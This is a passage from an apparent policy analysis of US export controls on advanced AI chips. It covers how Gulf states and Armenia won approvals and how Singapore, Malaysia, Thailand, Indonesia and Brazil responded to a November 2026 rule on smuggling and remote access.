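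Public investment promises raise a milder form of the same problem. If the UAE pays for a data centre in Texas, the United States gains computing power, which partly answers the complaint that exports move AI abroad. But the payment doesn't prevent the misuse of chips in Abu Dhabi. A poorer country with better export controls could therefore get fewer chips than a richer one with worse controls.

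### Which of the hosts' assets mattered

The largest change before the approvals was in Washington, where a new administration was more willing to use chips as a bargaining tool. Capital and energy help to explain why companies wanted to build in the Gulf, but not the timing of the approvals. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were already rich in money and gas in 2023, when the United States began to require licences for chip exports to them. Armenia had much the same power stations when it struggled to get 64 chips as when it got 41,000.

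Part of what the Trump administration wanted from each host was political. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" in the American and Israeli war against Iran, along with its trade, investment and export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* likewise presents the chips as a reward. Armenia could offer a peace agreement that Trump wanted to broker and a location on a route between Europe and Central Asia that avoids Russia and Iran.

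Azerbaijan's experience suggests that political cooperation alone was not enough to obtain chips. It initialled the same peace agreement as Armenia and has oil, gas and more money. JAMnews reports that Azerbaijan received a partnership document and the suspension of Section 907, a US law that restricts aid to its government. The report does not mention chips. Armenia already had Firebird, an American company with a site for the chips and investors to fund the project. Azerbaijan had no comparable project for Washington to approve.

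The size of the approvals seems to depend heavily on how much American companies get. In the plan reported for the UAE, American companies were to own four-fifths of the chips, and they will operate the data centres that hold two-thirds of Qatar's chips. Firebird is American, and an American customer will take most of Humain's latest expansion. None of the four countries has obtained chips on a large scale while insisting on owning and using all of them itself.

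Political value to Washington therefore explains the approvals better than money or energy does, though four successful cases from a single administration are weak evidence. Political value can also be shorter-lived than a gas field. The Next Web notes that nobody has published the terms of Armenia's licence or said what happens to it if the peace agreement fails. Armenia still has some leverage, because the route to Nakhchivan has not opened and Washington needs Armenia's cooperation to build it.

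## How Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have responded

The Gulf states and Armenia had to bargain before they could get advanced chips in quantity. Until 19 November 2026, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could order as many as they liked, unless they had a parent company in China or another country under an arms embargo. The governments of these five countries are now trying to keep access that they used to take for granted. None has openly defied the new US rule, but they have offered Washington quite different things.

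### What each country could lose

Malaysia has the most money at stake. Its government approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 0.4% of all approved investment in 2021. Their share was 35.2% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

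Malaysia has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 are operating. The 117 centres could together draw up to 23,500 MW. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) puts the industry's present capacity at 1,400 MW.

People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the current capacity serves the Chinese market. Not all of that is at risk, because some Chinese customers use Malaysian data centres for social media and online shopping, which may need few AI chips or fall under the exemption for recommender systems. The American share is harder to establish. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) could move 36% of their overseas capacity home, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. The two figures imply that US hyperscalers account for a little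 over a quarter of the pipeline.

Lenders reacted before the rule came out. By 13 November, bankers told Teoh, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped, and they expected delays of up to six months. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project, the only source for this claim, told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price, expecting Chinese clients to use half of it. Some of that capacity might never have been built even without the rule. Malaysian approvals had already slowed, from an average of 48 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half of 2026 to about 28 billion in the third quarter.

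Singapore has little land or spare power for huge data centres, so it has more to lose as a place where companies buy, finance and manage technology. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expects Singaporean companies to order fewer chips for delivery elsewhere because of the rule, but thinks the country can manage that. He is more worried about the small share of chips that local companies and data centres use themselves (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

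Thailand and Indonesia have attracted both American and Chinese money. In Thailand, Amazon has announced plans to spend $5 billion and TikTok $8.8 billion. Microsoft has promised $1.7 billion in Indonesia. These plans run over several years, and only part of the money would go on AI chips.

US chip controls could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's government is planning for its National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. The government plans to spend about 1 billion reais on the machine, which may need thousands of accelerators, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. Brazil also offers tax incentives for data centres under a scheme called Redata, but a Brazilian company that qualifies may still have to wait for an American licence to buy the chips.

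### Singapore: checks, but no enforcement of foreign rules

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so a Singaporean company can break the EAR without committing an offence at home. But Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around such controls or that break its own laws.

In practice, Singapore can act mainly when somebody lies, as in its server fraud cases. A company that honestly declares its purchases and rents the chips to a Chinese developer may not have broken any Singaporean law. Police found that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had knowingly given them inaccurate information. They issued a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, a mild outcome compared with what US officials suspect her of.

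Under this position, Singapore does not have to enforce every rule Washington may write in future, and it can keep trading with both powers. To make up for the limits of its own law, it offers to help American officials check chips in Singapore, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly over Super Micro's servers (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). This is only Singapore's account, but it makes it harder for the United States to portray Singapore as indifferent to smuggling.

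On 17 November, the day after the US announced the rule, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department. They agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for what Singapore calls trusted access, meaning that legitimate companies could keep getting advanced American technology. These arrangements could be anything from faster licence decisions to a list of exempt buyers like the one BIS gave the UAE in July. Neither government announced a number of chips or a date.

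Teo also pointed to the American AI companies moving in. OpenAI opened an applied AI laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, and Anthropic opened an office there and signed a memorandum with the government in October, according to *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). Their presence helps show that Singapore is a trusted partner, but it does little for a Singaporean cloud company that wants its own GB200s, because OpenAI and Anthropic can rent from American providers.

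### Malaysia: exit permits and an instruction to comply

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in writing its own rules. Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country, and must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Malaysian prosecutors can therefore use domestic law, rather than American law, to pursue a smuggler who has no permit.

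The permit has two large gaps. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so its permit records show which chips left lawfully but not how many should be in the country. It also does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. When the Megaspeed affair became public in November 2026, the trade ministry had to ask customs officials whether any of the chips that had entered Malaysia had left.

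On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because nobody had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. Between those statements, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give the government the information about users that the permit does not provide.

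After Washington announced the rule, Johari said data centres in Malaysia should comply with it. He also wanted clarification about licences and services to third parties, and asked for proof before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government planned to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). The rule took effect the next day, so operators with servers on order had to work out their duties themselves.

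On 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the ministry told Malaysia's investment agency to advise data centres not to host the companies, lease them space or serve them. This advice is probably broader than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology. Renting out an empty hall involves none of these. The ministry also corrected the US list, which had placed one of the companies, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the company is an Indonesian subsidiary with no data centre business in Malaysia.

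In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it agreed to cooperate in regulating trade in sensitive technology, to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. Taken literally, these terms would oblige Malaysia to do what Singapore declines to do. But both countries had to complete further legal steps before the agreement could take effect, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften, which left its future in doubt. When the ministry explained its advice on the seven companies, it cited Malaysia's commitment to a "rules-based trading environment" rather than the agreement.

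### Thailand and Indonesia: scrutiny and consultation

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. She promised to scrutinise the companies involved more closely, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment, as Ang reports.

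Neither answer commits the government to much. Closer scrutiny could mean anything from a questionnaire to a permit like Malaysia's. Indonesian police had at least searched Megaspeed's local company at the FBI's request, months before the rule.

### Why Brazil is on the list

Brazil is far from the smuggling routes that US prosecutors have described, and BIS has not named a Brazilian company or cited a case of diversion there. Queiroz therefore calls the listing preventive. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

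*Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) says the most likely reason for the rule is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, has said it will invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre there. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* also links the rule to this project, and argues that the rule is aimed at the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

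The project may well have drawn Washington's attention, but BIS did not need to list Brazil to control it. If ByteDance buys the chips itself, the headquarters test already requires a licence. If a Brazilian company buys them and rents them to ByteDance, the new control on remote access applies in any country, unless the chips only run recommender systems. Listing Brazil adds a check on every other local buyer, including the national laboratory. That makes sense if BIS fears that Chinese companies will use Brazilian fronts as they allegedly used South-East Asian ones, but it is a heavy burden to impose on a country because of one project that other rules cover.

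### China's threat of retaliation

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in a statement published in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so Beijing may have wanted something to bargain with there.

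Both ministries addressed Washington and threatened none of the five host countries. But a host government that shuts out Chinese tenants at Washington's request could still lose some Chinese investment, even if Beijing never announces a penalty. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about 38 billion ringgit of investment from Chinese companies and about 60 billion from American ones, across all industries.

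### What BIS threatens to do to tolerant hosts

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several consequences:

- **Import restrictions.** The United States could restrict goods that it buys from the host. BIS regulates exports, so this would need a different legal basis, such as the law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. For an exporter of electronics like Malaysia, it could cost far more than the loss of AI chips.
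- **New licence requirements for advanced chips.** The five countries already face one, but BIS could extend it to American-owned buyers or weaker chips. It could also impose one on a country that has none, such as Uruguay.
- **A lower status in the US export control system.** Moving a country to a less favourable group could end licence exceptions for many other products. Singapore, which is in Group A:6, has more to lose here than a country in no favoured group.
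- **Entity List designations and temporary export bans.** These would fall on the foreign companies and people involved in the evasion, not on the whole country.

BIS's summary of the rule includes no test for when a government tolerates evasion. A government clearly does if a minister knows of a smuggling ring and ignores it. It is much less clear whether Malaysia does so by not requiring data centres to name their users, or Singapore by declining to enforce US law. Because the standard is vague, governments have an incentive to do more than the minimum but cannot tell when they have done enough.

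### Local owners wait while American owners build

Because of the exemption for US-owned companies, a host can keep its data centres while its own companies become less competitive. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each want 5,000 GB200s for neighbouring sites in Johor, and each order would cost about $400 million. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, with the sites always full, each company would earn about $11 million a month in revenue. If the Malaysian company had to wait six months for a licence, it would lose about $66 million in revenue, or a sixth of the cost of the equipment.

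Malaysia as a whole would lose much less. It would still have the construction work, the electricity demand and any taxes it charges the American company, and Malaysian firms could still rent the chips. But the profits would go abroad, and fewer local companies would know how to run a large AI cluster. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment".

American companies may not fill the gap either. In November Trump announced a plan to restrict US companies from building data centres overseas, to keep AI infrastructure at home. The details are not final, but Xinhua mentions a proposed tax. Kenanga expects overseas investment to slow rather than stop completely, because some customers need a data centre nearby, some countries require local hosting, and the United States is short of power. Still, a host country that relied on the exemption could have local companies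 waiting for licences while Trump's plan discouraged exempt American companies from building there.

The rule can be defended on security grounds. Prosecutors have described smuggling through several of these countries, and a front company can easily evade the headquarters test. Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their users. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. US authorities also have far more power over an American owner than over a foreign one.

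The exemption can be seen as a commercial advantage for American companies, because it depends on a company's nationality and not on its record. In the largest smuggling case so far, the defendants include a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company, and the Texas, Florida and California cases also involved businesses in the United States. These were sellers, not owners of foreign data centres, so the cases do not prove that American cloud companies are unsafe, but they show that American ownership is no guarantee against diversion. Trump's plan to bring data centres to the United States also suggests that security is not the administration's only aim.

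The security argument justifies closer checks in the region better than it justifies exempting only Americans. BIS's licence decisions will be the best evidence of its motives. If BIS quickly approves a Singaporean company that accepts inspections and reports its customers, the rule will work mainly to screen applicants for security risks. A year's wait for such companies while their American competitors expand would strongly suggest a commercial motive.

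### How the bargaining works

1. **Washington can withhold chips, and can afford to wait.** A delay costs Nvidia and the server makers some sales, but they can sell many of the chips elsewhere. A prolonged dispute would also hurt US diplomacy in a region that Washington wants to build on American technology. Singapore, for one, is a founding member of Pax Silica.
2. **A host can withhold cooperation.** BIS has had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, while Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres. US officials therefore depend on local police, customs records and permission to visit. But a host that refuses visits exposes its own companies to BIS's Unverified List and itself to the charge of tolerating evasion, so its cooperation is worth more as an offer than as a threat.
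3. **Waiting costs the host more.** Local operators lose rent, and banks stop lending until the rules are clear. Data centres that were already above the threshold for Chinese customers also face the February licence deadline. Malaysia could turn to Huawei, but Huawei has too few chips to replace Nvidia on a large scale.
4. **Policing has a price.** If Malaysian operators turned away all their Chinese customers, they would have to refill about 700 MW, on the industry's own estimate. The new rule does not require that, because customers below the threshold and recommender systems can stay, but a nervous bank or chip supplier may insist on it.
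5. **Policing can also pay.** A host that knows which chips entered, where they are and who rents them can answer an accusation with records, as Malaysia did over the misplaced Megaspeed subsidiary. It can help honest companies support their licence applications, and it has a better case for leaving the list of five. BIS has not said what would get a country off that list, though.

A host's bargaining position also depends on when it makes its offers. Singapore offered to facilitate checks while it was asking for trusted access, so it can still link the two in negotiations. Malaysia told its data centres to comply before Washington had answered its questions, which may earn goodwill but leaves it with less to trade. Its main remaining offer is a proposed law on monitoring data centres, and it could still ask for faster licences before passing that law.
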